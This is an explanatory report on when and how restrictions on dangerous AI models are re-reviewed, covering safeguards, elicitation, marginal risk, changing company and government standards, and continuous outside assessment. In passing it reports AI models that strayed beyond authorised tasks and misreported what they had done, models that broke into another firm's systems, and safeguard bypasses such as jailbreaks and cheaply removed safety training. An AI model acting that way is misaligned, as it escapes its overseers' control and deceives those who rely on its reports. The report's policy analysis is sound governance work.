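# Periodic re-review of restricted AI systems: does it track real changes in risk?

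## What a restriction is and what a re-review decides

Some AI models could help a user break into computer networks or design a biological weapon, and others have acted outside their instructions in testing. Because of such risks, a developer may withhold a working model from general use, offer it only to approved users, or block some of its abilities. A model limited in any of these ways is a restricted AI system. Occasionally a government imposes the restriction. A re-review, which may happen months later, is an assessment of whether the restriction should stay, loosen, tighten or end.

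If the reviewers depart from the decision in force, in either direction, the outcome is a reversal. A reversal may occur because the model has become safer or more dangerous to offer, or because the first judgment was a close call that would have gone the other way with different testers or in a different week. Distinguishing these explanations requires some vocabulary, starting with what a restriction restricts.

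### Forms of restriction

A model is, physically, a very large file of numbers called weights, which a computer uses to turn a request into a response. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Most restrictions therefore start by keeping the weights on servers that the developer controls, and then limit who may send requests or which requests get a full answer. The main forms, with an example of each:

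- Withheld entirely: in September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had meant to put into ChatGPT, because the model strayed beyond its authorised tasks and misreported what it had done, as Rai reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026).
- Approved users only: Claude Mythos 5.2 goes to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists, according to its developer's product page, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.
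- General release with some abilities blocked: Claude Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, on open sale, with safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas.
- Barred to certain nationalities: the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two earlier Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, though only from 12 to 30 June 2026, by the timeline that Digital Policy Alert keeps.
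- Weights kept private: OpenAI and Anthropic serve customers worldwide through the cloud while the weights stay in the United States, as Reddie notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026).

These forms overlap. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same set of weights offered on two sets of terms, so a review judges a model paired with a kind of access. Whether the model is safe depends on who can use it and what is switched off. Even a model that its developer withholds entirely is used by the developer's staff. Anthropic told the news site Axios that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

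### The four inputs to a decision

The first input is what the model can do. Testers cannot read this off the weights, so they have to draw it out with prompting, tools and extra training, which is called elicitation. A model that fails when asked a bare question may succeed with better instructions, a set of software tools and many attempts, so weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. Models also develop abilities that nobody aimed for. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes a test in which the company's models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a problem from gene therapy. They beat specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task.

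An ability counts against a model only to the extent that it adds marginal risk, which is the risk beyond what people can already do with other models and tools. OpenAI faced the question of marginal risk in August 2025, before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on practical know-how for biological work. Models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, whose weights were already public, did about as well. But every developer can make the same comparison in turn, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a large one.

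The next factor is the safeguards, the measures that limit what users get from a model. Fable 5 launched with classifiers, separate AI systems that spot requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and pass them to a weaker model. Any judgment of whether these hold is again an estimate. Anthropic paid outsiders to attack them, and in more than 1,000 hours they found no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that lets a user work as if the safeguards were absent. The UK's AI Security Institute nonetheless made progress towards one in a brief test. The 1,000 hours of testing are better evidence about casual attackers than about a patient, well-funded group.

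Restrictions can also apply to access. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, propose that companies decide separately for each group of potential users (governments, trusted auditors, researchers, the public) and each way of using a model, from a chat window through retraining it on one's own data to downloading the weights. Practical barriers also limit access. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, calculated that running Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model at home takes at least eight top-end processors, which cost about $200,000, so a model that is free to download may still be too expensive for most people to run.

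The last input is the standard, the threshold or test assessors use to decide whether the risk is acceptable. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its stated test was whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Two careful panels could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the safeguards had reduced the risk enough.

Let R be the expected harm from giving a certain group a certain kind of access to the model, with safeguards in place. Nobody can observe R directly, so assessors produce an estimate, E, and restrict the model if E is above the standard, T.

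### What makes an assessment a re-review

A re-review determines whether E is still above T for a model that is already restricted. A first pre-release test estimates the same quantity but has no earlier decision to overturn. Monitoring use, by contrast, doesn't itself change the general terms of access. Anthropic keeps Mythos traffic for 30 days by default to look for misuse, and what it finds may lead it to close a customer's account or provide evidence for a later review, but the general terms stay the same until someone reconsiders them.

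Testing a successor model is the easiest thing to mistake for a re-review. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its first Mythos model to a small group of defenders and said it hoped to release such abilities widely once its safeguards were strong enough. In June it said the safeguards were strong enough and launched Fable 5. Fable 5 was a new model, with new weights as well as new safeguards, so the two decisions cannot show how the risk of offering the first model had changed. Anthropic has issued four Mythos models since April, and at that pace a replacement may arrive before anyone re-reviews the original.

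A re-review can happen on a scheduled date or after a trigger, such as the discovery of a new way around the safeguards. The reviewers can keep the restriction, loosen it (more users, fewer blocks), tighten it, or end it. Kembery and Reed use the terms "roll-forward" and "roll-back", and want companies to commit in advance to the conditions for each. Every outcome except keeping the restriction counts as a reversal. Keeping it is only weak evidence that the risk R hasn't changed, since R could have halved and still be above the threshold T.

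### Five sources of a reversal

Because the rule compares E with T, the answer can flip in five ways. First, R may have changed, and E with it. This is real change, meaning that the harm to be expected from giving the same access to the same model differs between the two dates. Second, R may have stayed the same while new evidence showed that the old E was wrong. Third, the standard T may have changed. Fourth, an error in one of the two assessments may have changed E for no reason connected with the model. Fifth, outside pressure may have decided the outcome regardless of E and T.

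Heron is a hypothetical AI model. Its developer tests it, with its safeguards on, against 50 simulated company networks, and will sell it to everyone only if it breaks into 15 or fewer. In January it breaks into 17, so the company limits it to approved security firms. In July the company re-reviews Heron and opens it to the public, announcing in a press release that after a thorough review it now considers the risk acceptable. This statement would fit each of the following histories.

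In the first case, engineers built a better filter in the spring. Heron now breaks into only 13 networks because the filter stops attacks that used to get through. A malicious customer really would get less out of it in July than in January.

In another, the July count is 17 again, but the company has six months of reports from the security firms. The firms had used Heron to attack their own live networks, with permission, and alarms caught it almost every time. The simulated networks used in the assessment had no alarms. The reviewers recheck the runs and conclude that only six of the break-ins would have gone unnoticed. Public access to Heron was no more dangerous in January than in July, but the January assessors had no way of knowing how often alarms would catch it.

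In another case, the count of 17 is undisputed, but the board has raised the limit to 20 because it now gives more weight to what small firms could gain from using Heron to test their own defences. Here only the standard has changed. Fortune (2025) reported a real change of this kind at OpenAI, which had earlier ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk" but would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" one if a rival had already released something similar.

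In the fourth history, the filter, the networks and the limit are unchanged, but when the testers run Heron again, it breaks into 13. If its true success rate is 30%, two runs of 50 will differ by four or more over 40% of the time by chance. January's count may have been unusually high or July's unusually low, and there is no way to tell which from the two counts. Anyone who sees only "17, then 13" can't distinguish this case from the one with the better filter.

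Finally, suppose the count is 17, the limit is 15, and a large customer has threatened to leave. The chief executive overrules the reviewers, so their assessment, though sound, does not affect the decision.

The January figure is misleading in both the second and fourth histories, but for different reasons. Suppose the company had repeated the whole January assessment the following week. In the fourth history, the count would have differed, perhaps 14 or 18, because of measurement error, the part of a result that varies between repeats even when nothing has changed. In the second, every repeat would have used the same networks without alarms and overstated the danger again. This is shared bias, an error in the same direction on every repeat. Repeating a test exposes measurement error but not shared bias, which takes a different kind of evidence to find.

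The sources can also be hard to separate. Suppose a rival publishes a model as good at hacking as Heron. If the company counts marginal risk, R has fallen and the change is real. If it counts all the harm that people do with Heron, R has barely changed, if at all, and releasing Heron because the rival released its model amounts to a new standard. How the change is classified therefore depends on a definition that the company may never have written down. Outsiders usually know even less. After the June order against Anthropic, Hoefer (2026) pointed out in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that the government's letter was not public and that even the trigger was in dispute. Officials were reacting to a reported bypass of the safeguards, while Anthropic said that other models on the market would do the same things, which is an argument from marginal risk.

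### Loosening that cannot be undone

A developer that serves a model from its own machines can restrict or restore access after release. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what else the developer can still do: watch for misuse, slow a customer down, cut a customer off, repair the safeguards, or retire the model. These changes can be quick. On the evening of the June order, Anthropic switched both models off for everybody because it could not sort its users by nationality, as Fortune (2026) reported. It began restoring access on 30 June, when the order ended. Cutting off access does not undo an attack that someone has already carried out, or take away a model that a competitor has already trained on the answers.

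Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer loses all of those options for their copies, because it has no connection to the machines running them and cannot find them all. The safeguards are also unlikely to survive. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing. People may therefore end up using a version that nobody assessed. High hardware costs slow the spread of copies but do not let the developer recover those already downloaded.

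This leaves a re-review with few options once the weights are public. The reviewers can still conclude that publishing them was a mistake, but they cannot tighten any restriction. A later review can reverse a mistaken decision to keep weights private, although that mistake does real harm in the meantime (Kembery and Reed mention delayed safety research and lost uses). No later review can reverse a mistaken release, so repeated reviews add risk. Suppose each review of a model that is too dangerous to publish has a 10% chance of clearing it by mistake, independently of the others. Over five reviews, the chance of at least one such mistake is 41%, and a single mistake is enough to make the weights permanently public.

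A common response is to release the weights last, because that step can't be reversed. In its 2024 survey of policy options, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) describes staged release, in which a developer gradually gives more people access while studying the effects. A commenter quoted in NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* proposes withholding the weights until people have used the model through the developer's servers long enough without substantial harm. This approach depends on keeping the weights private until then, because theft would irreversibly take them out of the developer's control without any review. Anthropic is setting up new computing systems to protect its weights from theft, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

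## When a re-review is due, and against what standard

A restriction stays in force until somebody reconsiders it. Some rules set a date for re-review, while others require one only after an event or a request from the developer. One recent proposal would have outside assessors working inside the company all the time. The reason for a re-review affects how to interpret a reversal. If reviewers meet because someone has found a way round the safeguards, they already have a reason to think that R, the expected harm, has changed. They have no such reason when they meet only because six months have passed, so error probably explains more of the reversals in those re-reviews.

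The standard, T, can also change between two reviews. Anthropic has rewritten its own standard several times since 2023 and has dated and explained most of the changes.

### From three months to six

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first voluntary framework of its kind for managing catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar policies (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). The original policy called for a round of tests every three months. In October 2024 the company reviewed its own compliance and found that it had finished the latest round three days late, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). Staff had used the extra days to improve their elicitation, which the company thought led to better results. In response, it doubled the interval to six months to avoid rushing the tests.

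The three-day delay is trivial, but its reason matters. The same review found that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model attempt a task several times and keeping the best answer. If a careful round of tests follows a hurried one, an unchanged model will seem to have become more dangerous, and a reviewer who has only the two scores may tighten a restriction without good reason. Longer intervals reduce this error, but a real change can then go unnoticed for longer.

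In the October 2024 revision, Anthropic also stopped specifying the tests in advance. Its most accurate tests were changing too often for its board to approve each one, so staff now had to argue, from the best evidence they had, that a model was far enough from a dangerous level. This makes sense for catching new dangers but is bad for comparing rounds, because different tests can give different results for an unchanged model.

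Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It began doing so in February. The report estimates the risk that remains after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and a designated safety officer approve the report and decide on any plans to release or develop models that depend on it. Anthropic also publishes an off-cycle analysis of a single model when it releases one significantly more capable than any it has publicly analysed, and within 30 days of concluding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed.

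Both triggers concern models that are new or newly worrying to Anthropic. A new bypass of an old model's safeguards, or a competitor's release, does not by itself require an off-cycle analysis and can wait for the next Risk Report. Risk Reports cover every publicly available model, but they do not cover a model used only internally unless its risks significantly exceed those in an earlier report. Anthropic could therefore shelve a model altogether without having to discuss it again. The policy requires each report to include a discussion of whether some earlier decisions to use a model internally still seem reasonable in light of new information, but it does not require this for decisions to withhold a model.

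OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have frameworks, and both companies make commitments on outside testing. OpenAI will use third parties "when available and feasible", and Google DeepMind "as appropriate" (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). Neither phrase sets a date or names an event that would start a review. Some state laws now set schedules. California requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, according to Williams and Freund, and Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with its AI law. These reports and audits provide information on risk and compliance, but someone would still have to decide whether a particular restriction should continue.

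### A right to ask

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can designate a general-purpose model as presenting systemic risk, which gives its provider extra duties, including assessing that risk. The designation is not a restriction, because it does not limit who may use the model, but the Act has an unusually explicit procedure that lets the provider reopen the decision.

Paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 52* lets the provider request a reassessment once six months have passed since the designation. The request must give objective and detailed reasons that have arisen since the designation. The Commission may still decline to reassess. If it reassesses and keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again.

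Requiring new reasons allows a re-review when the risk has really changed and discourages requests for a second opinion. Suppose the Commission had designated Heron, the hypothetical hacking model, in January. A better filter added in the spring would clearly count as a new reason. Six months of reports from security firms would probably count too, even though they would show that Heron had always been less dangerous than it looked. A repeat of the January test that produced 13 break-ins instead of 17 is harder to classify, because the result would be new but Heron would not have changed. The wording of the article does not settle whether rerunning an old test is enough. The Commission can also amend the criteria for designation, so the standard may have changed by the time the provider requests a re-review.

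The drawback is that some mistakes will last. If the Commission misread evidence it already had in January, the provider has no new reason to offer and would need another way to challenge the decision. US disability reviews, which look for medical improvement, have a similar problem. The six-month wait is easier to defend, because each extra review is another chance of a mistake in the provider's favour. With the 10% error rate assumed earlier, the chance of at least one such mistake in a year would be 72% with monthly reviews and 19% with twice-yearly reviews.

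Paragraph 5 applies only to models that the Commission has designated individually. A model that meets the Act's threshold for training compute or high-impact capabilities enters the category without a designation, and the article lets its provider argue for an exception when it first notifies the Commission. Under paragraph 5, a provider can ask only for a designation to be removed, while the Commission can add one on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

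### Early access in the United States

The American federal arrangements cover the weeks before a release. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order telling agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests. The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence.

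An earlier draft of the order had allowed 90 days, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, and the president had declined to sign it less than two weeks before. Even the shorter voluntary period may put some pressure on companies. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that companies that stay out may find it harder to win government contracts. But the order does not provide for re-review after release, and when the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models ten days later, it used export controls.

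Davis Wright Tremaine point out that the government can widen or narrow its reviews without telling the public, because the threshold is classified. So if officials worried about a model in August and had stopped worrying by December, outsiders could not tell whether the model's risk or the government's threshold had changed.

Officials had finished the framework by early August but gave no details of it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. It was still unpublished in September, and neither the government nor the companies had to release a review's results or even say that one had taken place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did say that his company had submitted its Astra model and found the process productive.

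On 29 September the president and six companies signed another voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). An internal team checks each company's controls, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again, and a committee of the board hears from both. The accord sets no common auditor or single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). If a company changed its auditor between two checks, the verdict might differ only because the new auditor used a different method.

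Most of these arrangements report on risk. Article 52(5) comes closest to a re-review, though what it reviews is a legal status.

| Rule | What starts it | What people examine | Stated condition for ending the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | The calendar, every 3–6 months | The risks of public models and some internal ones | None |
| Anthropic's off-cycle analyses | A significantly more capable or riskier model | The risks of that model | None |
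| EU Article 52(5) | A provider's request, after six months | A designation that brings extra duties | The model no longer presents systemic risks under the Act's criteria |
| US order of June 2026 | A developer's planned release | Hacking abilities before release | None, since the order imposes no restriction |

### Fixed dates, triggers and resident assessors

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where twenty-two specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance discussed when to update a risk model, a structured estimate of how an AI system could lead to harm. A restriction rests on the same kind of estimate. The specialists reached no consensus on how often to update a risk model, but they generally agreed that substantive changes in the evidence should prompt updates and that fixed dates alone were not enough.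 A fixed schedule can be too slow when things change quickly, and it wastes effort when they don't.

Jackson and colleagues list possible triggers for a re-review, including the release of a significantly more capable model, a documented attack of a new kind, the results of a new capability test, and the failure of a core assumption. People can't notice that an assumption has failed unless someone has written it down, so the paper describes a system that would record each assumption with its evidence and the assessors' confidence in it. For Heron, the assessors might record that its filter stops nine in ten of the attacks known in January. If a researcher then publishes an attack that the filter misses, the maintainers know which number to revise.

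A trigger of this kind gives reviewers a specific change to investigate, which a date does not. Test results are riskier triggers. If a company retests a model only after an unusually high score, the second score will tend to be lower, because extreme scores are often partly luck. The model will then seem to have become safer even if nothing has changed.

Triggers also depend on someone noticing them and wanting to act. Charnock and colleagues observe that many of the relevant events are visible only inside the developer, so outside evaluators rely on the company to report them accurately and in time. The developer and evaluators may then disagree about whether an event justifies a review, and some triggers occur only after the harm. Charnock and colleagues also warn of a selection effect when the developer chooses the timing of a review, because companies may be more willing to commission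 one when they expect a good result. A company that hopes to sell a restricted model to more customers has a similar reason to notice evidence for loosening the restrictions before evidence for tightening them.

Some of the workshop's participants wanted institutions outside the companies to collect incident reports and data on how people use the models, and turn them into triggers for review. One precedent they mentioned was NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation, which began because airlines hesitated to share data directly with regulators. Participants also worried that people who build risk models and test AI systems already lacked the resources to keep up.

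Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous assessment, in which outside evaluators work at the company with access similar to an employee's. In a small first trial in March 2026, one person from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research investigated an incident at OpenAI in which its models had broken into another firm's systems. The visit was planned for two days but took six because the evaluators needed to return with further questions.

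The main argument for a permanent presence is that companies often change their internal models, tools and monitoring, so findings from a short visit soon go out of date. Resident evaluators can see changes as they happen and check later whether a repair still works. The paper cites precedents from other industries. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at every plant, and bank supervisors keep staff at institutions with more than $500 billion in assets. The paper recommends detailed public reports at least every quarter, with separate investigations after serious incidents or major changes. Where this is not yet possible, it recommends combining periodic reviews with reviews after important events.

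Constant access requires evaluators and developers to commit staff indefinitely. Evaluators who work beside a company's employees for years may also lose some independence, so the paper suggests that colleagues who are not based there should periodically check their findings. The paper is mainly about how companies manage their own use of AI, rather than whether customers should have access to a restricted model. Constant access would make it easier to tell when the risk really changed, but it would also produce many noisy estimates. If the company reopened its decision whenever one of them crossed the limit, continuous assessment could cause more mistaken reversals than a review every six months. Evaluators can assess the model continuously even if the company reconsiders its decision less often.

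The calendar still has one advantage over both alternatives, because a date arrives whether or not anyone has noticed a change or wants a review. A fixed date is therefore a good backstop even where triggers start most reviews.

### When the standard moves

Anthropic's threshold for AI that can do AI research shows how much a standard can change. From March 2025 the policy had a lower level, for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and a higher level, for one that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the lower level. It added that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed this level was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like.

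Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the lower level. The remaining threshold was the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic had previously defined the higher level this way. Crossing the lower level would have required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels, and the new policy dropped that commitment.

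The company has since clarified the threshold twice. In April it specified that it meant doubling the rate of progress in AI abilities, which is harder than doubling researchers' productivity. In Anthropic's example, more computing and better algorithms together produce a ninefold gain in a baseline year. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, which is an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one. In July the company addressed the case where AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI's help, and AI tools keep it at ninefold. The tools have doubled the rate (3 × 3 = 9), but progress is no faster than before, so Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed.

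The biological threshold has changed as well. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons. Version 3.0 separated novel chemical and biological weapons from known ones, and in May 2026 the company revised the threshold for novel weapons to better match the threat it had in mind. Under the current wording, a model meets the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A model might substantially help a weapons programme without being able to replace such a specialist, so the same test results could exceed the 2025 threshold but not the current one.

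Anthropic has also made a more fundamental change to what it counts as its own risk. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". Under the current policy, it may proceed partly on the basis of marginal risk. It must then explain how its abilities and safeguards compare with its competitors', and if the argument plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, which at least lets readers see when the comparison with competitors made the difference.

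Anthropic's policy had clauses about rivals before version 3.0. Williams and Freund trace them to the first version, under which the company might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a catastrophe. The second version more broadly allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent measures. These earlier versions started from strong future safeguards that the company could weaken if others did not keep up, whereas version 3.0 starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if others strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. OpenAI also has a provision for responding to a rival's release.

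These clauses contain the policy's most explicit statement of what would end a restriction. If Anthropic alone has a highly capable model, or soon will, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses when the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. A competitor's progress could therefore end the delay even if the model and its safeguards had not changed.

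### Learning or convenience

A developer that changes its standard and then relaxes a restriction can say that it has learned something, and often it has. Anthropic set its first thresholds before it had much experience of testing models against them, and some were probably in the wrong place. In 2024, for instance, it decided that reaching its original threshold for a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without human help should prompt further tests rather than stronger safeguards. Keeping a threshold after finding that it measures the wrong thing would make reviews more consistent but not more accurate.

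Another argument for Version 3.0 was that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could mean expensive safeguards or even a pause. If so, the old standard may also have biased the assessments. Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, adds in *responsible scaling policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments.

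Anthropic's own explanation supports the case that it dropped its promise for convenience. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reports in *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. That is a reason the promise had become harder to keep, but it is not evidence that the models had become safer. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly but argues that it broke promises people had relied on. In a follow-up post, Mowshowitz notes that the company can change the new policy at any time, so the arrangement rests on trust.

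Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 and became more positive as they examined it. They thought Anthropic would probably never have paused, and preferred honesty about that to a commitment the company would not keep. They point out that Anthropic's existing safeguards stayed in place. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting, and that Anthropic largely evaluates its own work.

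Both explanations can be true of the same revision. The change to the pause commitment looks mainly like a response to competition, because that is how Anthropic justifies it. The new research threshold is harder to judge. Anthropic introduced it two weeks after saying it was becoming difficult to rule out that a model had reached the old one, which is suspicious timing. But a comprehensive rewrite must have taken longer than two weeks, and a threshold that nobody can assess with confidence is a good candidate for replacement. It is easier to believe that a new standard reflects learning if the developer adopts it before knowing which models it will help, and if the same reasoning sometimes leads to a stricter rule.

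### Re-scoring the old evidence

Whatever the motive, it is possible to check whether a new standard was responsible for a particular reversal. The reviewers take the evidence behind the earlier decision and apply the new standard to it. Then they apply the old standard to the new evidence. Suppose Heron's developer restricted it in January under a limit of 15 break-ins, and in July raised the limit to 20 and released it. The explanation depends on the two counts:

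| January count | July count | January's evidence under the new limit of 20 | July's evidence under the old limit of 15 | What was enough to lift the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 17 | Release | Restrict | The new limit |
| 22 | 13 | Restrict | Release | The new count |
| 22 | 17 | Restrict | Restrict | Only the two together |
| 17 | 13 | Release | Release | Either one |

If the count stays at 17, the company should say that it now accepts more risk, since it has no basis for saying that Heron has become safer. If the count falls from 22 to 13, the new limit does not explain the changed decision, but the reason for the fall is still unknown. If the count falls from 17 to 13, the company could truthfully mention the lower count in a press release and leave out the higher limit, even though the higher limit would have been enough by itself to change the decision.

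If Anthropic had concluded on 10 February that Opus 4.6 could do an entry-level researcher's job, it would have had to make an affirmative case. The threshold that applied from 24 February, compressing two years of progress into one, is much higher. The same evidence would probably have fallen short of it, and the obligation would have disappeared without any change in the model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August, which METR later criticised on other grounds, opens by listing the thresholds that had changed since the previous report. Readers can use such a list to see which earlier judgments to re-score.

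Re-scoring works best when the company has kept the original test results and both standards are numerical. It is harder when the new standard covers something the old tests did not measure. For example, results on how much a model helps beginners may be little guide to whether it could replace a leading specialist. Re-scoring is harder still for the safety recommendations in Anthropic's current policy, which call for a "strong argument" that risk is contained. A company could give the old file to reviewers who do not know the later decision and ask whether it contains such an argument, but two groups of reviewers might disagree.

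## How risk can change while the model stays the same

Re-scoring can show whether the standard T has changed, but not whether R, the expected harm, has changed. R can change even if the model's weights in July are identical to those in January.

The model's weights alone don't determine R. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) make the general point that risk depends on both a model and its context, including the terms of access, and that estimates of risk may change over the model's life. Jackson and colleagues likewise focus on whole systems, including their tools and interfaces, rather than on models alone.

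A rough formula makes the point clearer:

R = N × p × D

Here N is the number of times a year that people try to do harm with the model, p is the share of attempts that succeed, and D is the average damage from a success. Suppose that if Heron, the hypothetical hacking model, were public, people would make 200 attempts a year, one in twenty would succeed, and each success would cause $1 million in damage. R is then $10 million a year. A better filter that halves p brings R down to $5 million. If the number of attempts then doubles, R returns to $10 million. The model's weights stay the same throughout, and a reviewer who sees only the first and last values of R would miss both changes.

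At least six things can move these numbers: better tools, changes in the safeguards, different users, repairs by defenders, rival models and theft.

### Better elicitation and tools

People keep improving elicitation after a developer has finished a model, and the improvements nearly always raise p.

Anything that makes attempts at an attack cheaper raises the risk from the same weights, because attackers can try more times. The British and American governments' AI testing bodies (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) ran Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ten times against a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of the ten runs. If 10% is the true success rate, someone who can afford ten attempts has a 65% chance of at least one success.

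Extra training may matter more. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (known abroad as Z.ai) said that the hacking abilities of its GLM-5.3 model emerged during post-training, the stage after initial training. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Its predecessor GLM-5.2, released about two months earlier, scored 24% when the government testers ran it.

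This is only a rough measure of speed, because different testers produced the two scores and GLM-5.3 has new weights, which strictly makes it a successor model. A better measurement would keep the weights fixed and add the best tools available at each date. The comparison is still relevant because the owner of a withheld model could also train it further, as could anyone who had downloaded the weights.

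A higher score can mean that R has risen or that the earlier estimate was too low, depending on what criminals were already using. Suppose Heron's testers first use a new hacking toolkit in July, and the count of break-ins goes up. If criminals got the toolkit in the spring, R has risen since January. If they had been using it since the previous year, R was already that high in January and the January estimate was too low.

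### Safeguards that improve or fail

Safeguards can move p in either direction, because engineers can improve a filter and outsiders can find a way round it. Once a method for getting round the filter is public, expected harm rises even though the weakness was there from the start, because people who could never have found the method themselves can now copy it.

The effect can be large. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report tests at Anthropic in which simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own models with their safeguards on. The gap is wide, though Anthropic is not a neutral judge of a competitor.

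People can quickly lose confidence in a safeguard. Despite the 1,000 hours of outside testing, officials were reacting to a reported but disputed bypass of Fable 5's safeguards less than two weeks after its launch.

Many capability tests cannot detect such changes. When UK AISI / CAISI compared Kimi K3 with American closed models, they switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities. That is a sensible way to measure ability, but a test without safeguards will give the same score whether the safeguards have since improved or stopped working.

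### A different set of users

The group of approved users can grow while an "approved users only" rule stays the same. On 5 November 2026 OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to selected customers of Daybreak Red, its access tier for authorised offensive security work. It planned to extend access to every approved Daybreak Red customer within weeks, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

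Suppose each customer independently has a one in 1,000 chance per year of misusing the model or losing control of an account. The chance of at least one such failure in a year is 5% with 50 customers and 86% with 2,000. A developer can offset some of this added risk by checking customers more carefully. OpenAI introduced extra identity and account-security requirements with GPT-6 Cyber, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

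Growth within a class of customer that the developer has already approved is a real change, and it may happen without any review. Opening the model to a new class of customer loosens the restriction, so that change is decided at a re-review rather than discovered there.

The people outside the programme can change as well. OpenAI also said in November that it was seeing more attempts to misuse AI. For a model on general sale with some abilities blocked, more attempts raise N, even though the terms are the same for everybody.

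### Repairs, and the time to make them

Defenders lower R by fixing the weaknesses that a model could exploit. Project Glasswing offered defenders a head start on attackers by giving them Anthropic's first Mythos model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. Fasano and colleagues write that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

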